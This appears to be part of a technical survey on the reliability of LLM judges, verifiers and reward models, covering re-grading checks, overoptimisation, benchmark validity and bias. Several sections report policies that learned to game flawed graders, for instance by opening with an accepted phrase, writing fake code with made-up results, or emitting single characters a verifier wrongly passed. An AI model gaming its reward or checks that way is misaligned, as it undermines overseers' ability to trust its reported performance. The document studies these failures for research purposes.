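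These examples don't show that a leaderboard's order is reliable in general. Their judges apparently made fairly similar errors on every model, whereas Hugging Face's old checker and HAL's missing grades affected some systems far more than others. Two rankings can also correlate highly even when the error for one model in a long list is large.

### Checks for a re-graded score

Before using a new grader, the researcher should rerun the old one on the saved outputs. If it doesn't reproduce the old results, something other than the new grader has changed. When Liu re-graded one model's banking conversations, the result matched τ²-bench's official score of 24.74%, which is good evidence that Liu had the right files and code.

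The results should then include the number of grades that changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass for every model, and preferably for every prompt. In the τ²-bench telecom files, a long list of passes becoming fails would have been an obvious warning. Liu also recommends that a re-grading command stop with an error instead of printing a score when too many replayed tool calls return different output than they did originally.

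Each score also needs its graded fraction, the share of outputs that the grader judged, with ungraded outputs counted separately from fails. This fraction is rarely available. *Rollout Cards* (Liu, 2026), which proposes a standard for publishing agents' records, found that none of 50 code repositories reported failed or skipped runs. It also found that changing only the reporting rule on saved runs could reverse rankings.

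The grader's version has to cover everything that can change a verdict: the code, its settings, the reference answers or tests, and the software libraries. For a reward model it also includes the exact model and the score needed to pass, and for an LLM judge it includes the exact model, the prompt and the material shown to it. Recording the version isn't always enough to make a re-run possible. *DistressBench* couldn't re-run the closest alternative to its panel because the service it used had withdrawn four of the candidate judges. Saving every individual verdict along with the outputs at least lets later researchers count the verdicts that change.

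## Does agreement survive when a model is trained against the grader?

Agreement between a grader and true correctness can fall once a policy trains on the grader's scores. Training makes whatever the grader accepts more common, so if the grader wrongly accepts a kind of output the policy can easily produce, an error rate measured before training soon stops applying. Random errors do much less damage. Benchmark scores help rule out poor reward models, but they don't reliably predict which of several decent ones will train the best policy.

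### How training changes an error rate

Suppose a grader accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase and otherwise makes no mistakes. Before training, 2% of the policy's wrong answers open with the phrase, so the false positive rate is 2%. After training, 90% of them do, so the rate rises to 90%, although the grader hasn't changed.

A single hard question is enough to start this. The policy writes eight wrong answers, one of which opens with the phrase. That answer gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0. The average reward is 0.125, so the algorithm makes the phrase more likely and the other openings less likely. A perfect grader would give all eight answers 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the question. Unlike a correct answer to one question, the phrase is also rewarded on every other question.

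False negatives can become rarer in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to put their answers in a box, where Math-Verify could read them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random grader errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct, as if a coin toss sometimes reversed the verdict, so the policy can't change the rates of these errors. The chance of a systematic error depends on the prompt or the output, for instance on a keyword, so its rate can change as the policy changes.

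### Random errors mostly slow learning

Let $r$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. With random errors, the formula for the observed pass rate also gives an output's average reward, $\text{FPR}+J\,r$. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of all the outputs to the same prompt. If $\bar r$ is the share of those outputs that are correct, this leaves

$$(\text{FPR}+J\,r)-(\text{FPR}+J\,\bar r)=J\,(r-\bar r)$$

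J therefore scales the learning signal. If half the outputs are correct, a perfect grader gives correct outputs a signal of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. A grader that accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones gives them +0.25 and −0.25 on average. Many algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which rescales the signal again.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with noisy graders, concludes that a policy still improves if J is positive, though more slowly than it would without grading errors. If J is zero the policy stagnates, and if J is negative it gets worse, however long it trains. False positives were often more harmful than false negatives at the same J. In code experiments with a J of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without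 errors.

Some policies tolerate a lot of noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although in theory a J of 0.4 should only slow learning. Slower learning also lowers the final score if the training budget is fixed.

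A model's accuracy can rise even when the rewards contain no information. In another experiment in the survey, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on newer problems. The cause is still disputed, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could fill in the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Results for this model on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence about any grader.

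### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to a perfect checker and used it to grade the answers, so they knew each model's true accuracy throughout training.

When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the policies stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When it accepted answers that were only close to correct, almost every output earned a reward by about step 50, which left the policies little to learn from, and their true accuracy levelled off too low.

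Two more checkers accepted any output that contained a keyword. With "Certainly" as the keyword, the policy put the word at the start and mostly kept doing the arithmetic correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a perfect checker. With "python", the policy learned to write something resembling a program, followed by a made-up result, instead of doing the arithmetic, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

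A checker's overall error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could make accuracy collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but only caused accuracy to level off. A likely reason is that a policy prone to small slips gets the most reward by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer only if the range is symmetric.

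According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy in these experiments followed the product of how often the policy produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger earned. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Graders in actual use can fail the same way. In one experiment in the survey, an LLM judge wrongly accepted a stock opening phrase, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of that phrase. With another judge, 5 of 10 mathematics training runs that differed only in random seed collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. A small policy trained on a process reward model's scores fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K. With a different process reward model, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its solutions, which means much of the gain came from wording.

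Weak unit tests did less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with MBPP's incomplete tests. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. Over 800 steps, the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow in any of three model families, and in one it shrank. Perhaps the gaps in the tests differ between problems, so no single trick works on all problems.

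Although the average was stable, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an audit before training could identify. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of it.

### Training with rules and with a model-based verifier

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, compared mathematics graders on saved answers and in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from DeepScaleR. Math-Verify was the only grader in one run, while in the others a language model rechecked every answer that Math-Verify rejected.

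One of these verifiers was a small DeepSeek model. The team also fine-tuned a copy of it to verify answers with shorter, more focused reasoning. The precision and recall below are averages over saved answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The policy's scores are averages over six benchmarks. Its average started at 39.8% with rule-based grading and 42.6% with GPT-4o as the grader.

| Verifier for answers that Math-Verify rejects | Precision | Recall | Policy's best score, rule-based grading | Policy's best score, GPT-4o grading |
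|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 73% | 62% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 57.8% | 60.0% |

The most accurate verifier didn't produce the best policy, and all three verifiers led to nearly the same scores. But these are the best scores from each run, so they don't reflect what happened later in the run with the fine-tuned verifier.

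At each saved checkpoint, the team sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply and diverged widely from GPT-4o's assessment. Benchmark accuracy then fell and training collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or long meaningless text, and the verifier accepted both. Fine-tuning had improved the verifier's precision and recall on saved answers, so a developer who relied on those figures would have chosen the version that failed in training.

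Math-Verify's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training, but Math-Verify marked some correct answers as wrong. A policy trained with Math-Verify alone scored about the same as an earlier model (54.5%) that had trained on a tenth as much data, all of it easier. Adding the original DeepSeek verifier raised the score by 3.2 points.

That gain shrinks to 2.0 points when GPT-4o grades the benchmarks. Nearly all of the drop comes from Minerva Math, where the policy trained with the DeepSeek verifier led by 3.7 points under rule-based grading but trailed by 3.3 under GPT-4o. Much of the remaining gain comes from a 7.5-point lead on a competition set. All scores on that set are multiples of 2.5 points, which is consistent with 40 questions, so the lead would be three questions.

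Even so, rejecting correct answers probably does harm training, because other results are similar. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.3 points from the combined grader, with 25.7% more training time, and gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points from the TinyV verifier, which also re-checks rejected answers.

Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to about 470 problems. Fine-tuning the DeepSeek model raised its acceptance of answers with misleading openings from 21.7% to 35.0%. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers of each of the six main kinds. Verifiers that write out their reasoning were usually much easier to mislead.

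Such tests can reveal a weakness, but they can't predict whether a policy will learn to exploit it. The original DeepSeek verifier accepted meaningless text in 20.8% of cases and the fine-tuned one in 10.6%, yet only the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier learned to write such text. Each verifier has only one reported run, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

### Reward overoptimisation

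Researchers who train policies on reward models call a similar failure overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising throughout training while true quality rises at first, then levels off and often falls.

Measuring true quality this way would take many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model, typically a large one, in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of outputs, smaller proxy reward models learn from those labels, and the policy trains on a proxy's scores. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation. The paper acknowledges that human labels may also fail to match what people really want, a source of error this setup leaves out.

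Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned the pattern into a number. They worked on mathematics, where accuracy can serve as the true reward. The distance between the initial policy and the optimised one is $x=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-N selection it equals $\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$, or 5.93 for N = 1,024. They fitted the reward at each distance with the curve

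$$R(x)=x(\alpha-\beta x)$$

If α and β are positive, this curve rises until $x=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the proxy-reward and true-reward curves, divided by the area under the true-reward curve. It is zero if the curves coincide.

For 14 reward models, this measure accounted for over 70% of the variation in results from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. But it requires more than 500,000 scores from each reward model, so Kim and colleagues tested which benchmark designs could predict it with fewer scores. The table gives the share of variation (r²) that some of these designs explain for one policy.

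| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three stylistic versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
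| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The original RewardBench's mathematics section uses the first design. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and the rewritten ones average 407, so a reward model can tell correct solutions from wrong ones by length. Using wrong solutions from several models works much better, probably because they contain a wider range of mistakes.

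One design predicted overoptimisation almost perfectly but predicted PPO results less well than some others, with an r² of 0.74 against more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. With only 14 reward models, the gap could also be due to chance.

### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

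Frick and colleagues compared reward models' scores on their Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark with users' votes on language models trained using those reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 outputs for each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine reward models, the researchers paired the top-scored output for each prompt with another whose rank they had drawn at random. They then trained nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's pairs, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the top-scored outputs more likely without any new scoring. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons, cast 12,190 votes between the nine trained models and three models without this training.

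| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| No further training | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
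| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The margin of error is about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models brought no detectable improvement. The correlation between the table's two columns is about 0.6, but only about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B. InternLM2-7B did well here even though it had tended to score failing programs above passing ones on MBPP-Plus.

A reward model's accuracy at predicting users' votes was a better guide to the result of training than its accuracy at judging correctness, as one would expect when the result is also measured by votes. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measures and that result, and a negative correlation for the original RewardBench. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the result better than its average score, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. But the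 experiment has only nine data points, and it doesn't show which reward model made the policy correct more often.

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 with PPO, in which the reward model keeps scoring new outputs as the policy changes. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. The starting model scored 54.1%, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3%.

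Policies trained against reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores performed worse. Above a score of about 50, however, performance levelled off near that of the DPO version, and reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. This held only if the reward model came from the same family of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. A reward model built on Llama Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even with a top benchmark score. Changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy didn't remove the gap.

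The cause of this mismatch is unclear. RewardBench 2 scores still predicted how well reward models picked the best of 16 outputs from the same Tulu model, so the mismatched reward models could apparently rank the policy's outputs at the start of training. Their problems may begin with the outputs that appear later in training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy, instead of using the finished reward model.

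Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had more control over the errors. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, reversing a different share of the labels in each copy. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. They then trained policies on the proxies and measured each policy's improvement as a fraction of the improvement available from training on the gold model.

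Accuracy predicted the result moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. On mathematics prompts alone, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.15. Among proxies with similar accuracy, the gold score fell late in optimisation for some but not for others. These reward models shared a network and most of their labels, so the study probably leaves out many of the differences between real ones. Its mathematics results also measure agreement with another reward model, not correctness.

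### Some reward errors do no harm

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically why this is misleading. In their simplest case, where changing one output's probability says nothing about the others, training changes the log-weight $z$ of an output $y$ at the rate

$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

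where $\pi(y)$ is the output's probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. Outputs that are already common therefore change fastest.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.818. The upward push is 0.0018 for the best output and 0.16 for the mediocre one, about 90 times as much. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, and progress toward the best one nearly stops. The grader would have helped by wrongly giving the mediocre output −1, because the policy would then have moved straight to the best one.

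An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the policy's average, because training won't make the output more common. It is also harmless if the policy almost never produces the output, but the proof of this covers a fixed amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer the output has to be, so the result is consistent with the collapses that began with rare triggers.

Shang and colleagues used this idea to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse outputs score below the policy's average. They trained each of four small policies on general requests with 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the true standard. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

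The same paper also tested partial credit from a checker. Each prompt had two constraints, and the policy earned either half a point for each one it met or a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while all-or-nothing rewards could teach it both. The opposite happened with some pairs of constraints, so neither rule is always better.

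### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies compare graders across different ranges of accuracy. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Within a narrower range, accuracy predicts the results of training much less well. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on saved answers, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. The levelling-off in RewardBench 2's PPO runs also fits this pattern.

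The two studies also define success differently. Kim and colleagues measured true accuracy on mathematics problems, and their best designs predicted overoptimisation very well. Shang and colleagues used one reward model to judge the effect of others on general requests, which have no single right answer, and found only weak correlations.

Whether agreement survives also depends on the training method. With DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, the policy writes all its outputs before the reward model scores them, so it can't find new errors in the reward model during training, whereas with PPO it can, because it keeps writing new outputs and having them scored. Both Malik and colleagues and Huang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint, which hides collapses late in training. To pick that checkpoint, a developer needs a grader more trustworthy than the one used in training.

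*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's outputs may be misleading, because in training it will score the policy's own outputs. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on outputs sampled from the policy, but this is compatible with the warning because training changes the policy's outputs. In their tests, accuracy at telling good outputs from middling ones better predicted PPO results, and accuracy at telling middling outputs from poor ones better predicted best-of-N results. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the reward model has to be accurate on better outputs than the initial policy usually writes.

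The most direct remedy is to measure the grader's errors again during training, on the policy's current outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting these errors at the start and end of training, along with a trusted grader's reward. A trusted grader can also replace the faulty one on some steps. In the arithmetic experiments, using it every tenth step let policies that would have levelled off reach nearly full accuracy, though later. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

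## When is a reward model a valid evaluation tool?

A reward model's score is valid evidence for a claim if there is good reason to think the score tracks what the claim is about. Evaluators mostly use scores to claim that an output is correct, that people would prefer it, or that one model is better than another. Each claim needs its own test, because a reward model's scores can be valid evidence for one claim but not another. On code, for example, InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with most users' votes but scored failing programs above passing ones more than half the time.

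### Claims about a single output

To judge whether an output is correct, an evaluator needs a threshold and the error rates at that threshold. *Hybrid Reinforcement* measured error rates for AceMath-7B-RM and several checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems, including many problems chosen because their answers are hard to match by rule. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

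| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based script | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Math-Verify, called directly | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Math-Verify, called through the VERL training library | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
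| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

AceMath outperforms the model-based verifier and two of the three rule-based checkers. The third rule-based checker is much better than AceMath, even on problems that put checkers at a disadvantage.

The bigger worry is that the threshold and error rates from one set of solutions would have been badly wrong for the other. In the *Noise-corrected GRPO* test, AceMath rejected 39.2% of correct solutions at a threshold of zero. Here it rejects only 8.3% at a threshold of 1. The threshold has to rise to 7 before AceMath rejects a similar share to the earlier test, and it then accepts 18.1% of wrong answers, compared with 2.0% in the earlier test, whose wrong solutions were deliberate corruptions.

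An evaluator needs people's votes to support a claim that people would prefer an output, and correctness is a weak substitute for those votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) had a language model score responses from 0 to 10 on factual accuracy alone. In 67,321 comparisons where the two responses got different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one 58% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. Some of the disagreement must come from the judge's errors, since its scores correlated at only 0.76 with a second judge's. But people also vote on tone, length and clarity, which the judge was told to ignore.

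### Claims about two models

A grader can misjudge many outputs and still rank models correctly. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about perovskite solar cells. A system that queries a database was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% to 19.6% for four text-search systems and 4.2% for a system with no search.

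When the judge was given the retrieved material but not the reference answer, it scored the database system at 52.2%, almost exactly the system's true accuracy. But it accepted 26.0% of the system's wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of its correct ones. About a quarter of its verdicts were therefore wrong, and the score was accurate only because the two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

With Claude as the judge, the same kind of grading ranked the six systems correctly except for one pair, whose true accuracies differ by 0.7 points. This is less impressive than it sounds because the best and worst systems are far apart in accuracy. Local judges that saw only the question and the answer did much worse, and favoured the system with no search over those that searched. Presumably a fluent guess looks as good as a measured value to a judge with nothing to compare it with.

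Even with a decent judge, the result of a close comparison can depend on which judge is used. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot with 30 test cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than another model when a Haiku model was the judge (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the difference was −0.02 and the two models were indistinguishable.

False positives do more damage when a model gets several attempts at each problem. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) points out that a problem counts as solved if the judge approves any one of 32 attempts. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong programs and its errors are independent, a model that never writes a correct program will still appear to solve 81% of the problems, and may be hard to distinguish from a good model.

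### Are reward models just metrics?

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job. Both give generated text a score that should match human judgement. Before learned reward models became common, researchers also used metrics as rewards, training translation and summarisation systems on BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference. The systems learned to write broken sentences that scored well.

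Despite this history, researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and found that under 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Two experiments then test what reward-model researchers might be missing.

In one reward-model benchmark for translation, the grader has to pick the translation that people rated higher. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the benchmark's hard pairs and compared it with the two best language models from the original study.

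| Grader | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% | 72.3% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% | 71.5% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% | 68.0% |

Gehrmann stresses the translations out of English, where CometKiwi came first in one direction and within a point of first in the other. For translations into English, it was 12 and 18 points behind GPT-4o. The scores are all whole numbers, which is consistent with about 100 pairs per direction, so a lead of six points could be luck. Even so, such a small, old metric came strikingly close, and the benchmark hadn't included any translation metric as a baseline.

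In the other experiment, several language models judged whether a source article supports everything in its summary. They received the same instructions as the human raters in SEAHORSE, a large set of human judgements of summaries, and their verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.42 to 0.50. A dedicated metric trained on SEAHORSE data reached 0.59.

The language models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, so noisy labels probably limit how well any grader here can score. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries. They apparently rely on similar features, so one is a poor check on the other.

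These results provide little evidence about trained reward models, because the large graders in both experiments were mostly prompted language models. They do support the narrower conclusion that a small specialised grader can compete with a large general one when there is one well-defined quality to judge and plenty of labelled examples. In such cases, an evaluator should try a small grader as a baseline.

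Gehrmann also distinguishes metrics from reward models used in training. A metric usually measures one quality with a standard definition, so organisations can compare results. A reward model has to score many kinds of output according to its developer's policies, including when to refuse a request. Its score therefore partly measures how well an output fits those policies, which is a problem when evaluating another company's model.

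### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model produces written reasons for its judgments, so researchers can compare them with the reasons people give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a user who asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts took this to mean 100 characters and preferred response B, noting, among other reasons, that response A exceeded the limit and never named the product.

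OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked B too. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, including the broken character limit, but o3-mini gave none of them. Instead, it credited B for its emoji and for a heading containing "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters. It might have given the same credit to a response that had this heading but broke the limit.

Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency. A language model splits each expert's explanation into separate points, the grader lists its five most important reasons, and another language model matches the two lists one to one. Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that the grader found. o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4.

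That figure doesn't mean that 60% of the best model's reasons are wrong. Some explanations had as many as seven points, so a list of five reasons couldn't match them all, and a grader may notice a real flaw that the expert didn't mention. The measure seems stable, since two different matching models gave almost identical scores and the ranking of graders was similar on a separate set of creative-writing examples with other annotators.

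*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter yes-or-no version. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair, or combines human-written ones, and then decides whether the grader's reasoning contains the decisive point. The paper calls a right verdict with the wrong reasoning "spurious correctness". The table gives pairwise accuracy and the share of right verdicts that were spurious.

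| Grader | HelpSteer3, accuracy | HelpSteer3, spurious | RewardBench 2, accuracy | RewardBench 2, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 88.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% |
| The same, trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% |
| The same, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% | 3.4% |
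| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 92.0% | 1.7% |

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B are about equally accurate as graders. Lai and colleagues used each of them to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the rewards rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This is consistent with the policy learning to produce the superficial features RRM-32B had relied on, but the two graders may differ in other ways, and one pair of runs can't isolate the cause.

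Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone slightly raised its accuracy but made its reasoning worse. To fix this, Lai and colleagues rewarded the model only when its verdict was right and its reasoning matched the reference. Spurious verdicts became rarer and accuracy rose.

Bad reasons for a grader's verdicts limit how far its measured accuracy generalises. If a grader picks the right output because it has a tidy list, it stays accurate only as long as the better outputs have tidier lists. But a written explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict, so a bad explanation is stronger evidence against a grader than a good one is in its favour. Discriminative reward models produce no explanations, so researchers can test what drives their scores only by changing the input.

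### Does the verdict survive realistic changes?

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model suitable for a situation if realistic changes to the input, such as typos or a different format, don't lower its average confidence by more than a set margin. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred output beats the other one. It can fall long before the ranking flips, so it gives earlier warning than accuracy does.

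For each pair of outputs, the method computes the confidence before the change minus the confidence after it. With $\overline{\Delta}$ for the average drop over $N$ pairs and $s$ for its standard deviation, the effect size and test statistic are

$$d=\frac{\overline{\Delta}}{s},\qquad t=d\sqrt{N}$$

Suppose typos lower confidence by 0.03 on average over 400 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then $d$ is 0.2 and $t$ is 4. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a $t$ this large, the method randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and recomputes $t$ each time. It rejects the reward model as unsuitable only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than the margin.

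Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of change. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a perfectly robust reward model would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so they apply a correction that limits the share of false alarms. They report that higher measured risk was associated with worse results when developers used the reward models for alignment.

The method has two weaknesses. First, a pass can simply reflect too little data, because the same drop measured on 20 pairs gives a $t$ of only 0.9. Second, the definition applies the margin to the drop in confidence, but the decision rule applies it to $d$, which is large whenever the drop is consistent. A drop of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.002 gives a $d$ of 0.5, although the scores have barely changed. An evaluator should report the drop itself and the number of reversed rankings alongside $d$.

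### High benchmark scores and social bias

A benchmark score may also be a poor predictor of qualities that the benchmark doesn't cover. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models on safety, morality, ethics and stereotypes. For the 24 with published scores on the original RewardBench, those scores correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on the social tasks that have labelled answers. They correlated at 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and 0.52 with avoiding religious ones, but at −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. With 24 models, the last figure is compatible with no relationship at all, but even then the benchmark would be a poor proxy for avoiding gender stereotypes.

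Leading reward models tended to prefer the sentence that goes against the stereotype for race and religion, and the stereotypical one for gender and profession. These preferences averaged near zero, so a model could look neutral because its biases cancel.

The study also shows that test scores can easily misrepresent a reward model's abilities. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the highest benchmark score of the five models examined in detail, was 39.4% accurate on properly matched pairs in the common-sense ethics subset. Its accuracy rose to 99.6% when the prompt stated what the response should do. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rightly warn against reading the low scores on this subset as poor ethical judgement.

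### Grading a model with the reward model that trained it

Selecting outputs or training a model against a reward model almost automatically raises scores on that reward model. In the extreme case, the scores are pure noise that follows a bell curve. If a developer then samples 16 outputs per prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the kept outputs will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on that reward model, although they are no better than the rest.

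A model closely related to the original reward model will show part of the same false improvement. If its scores correlate at 0.5 with the original model's noise, it will show an improvement of 0.88 standard deviations. One reward model can therefore appear to confirm another's mistakes when the two share a base network or training data, and the SEAHORSE result suggests that the same can happen with two language models from different companies.

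The problem extends beyond training rewards. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes evaluators grading retrieval systems with the same kind of language model that those systems use to rank passages or filter training data. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warns in its guidance on auditing LLM judges that they may favour related models. Alexander found that models overrate their own data science projects, which is direct evidence of a similar bias.

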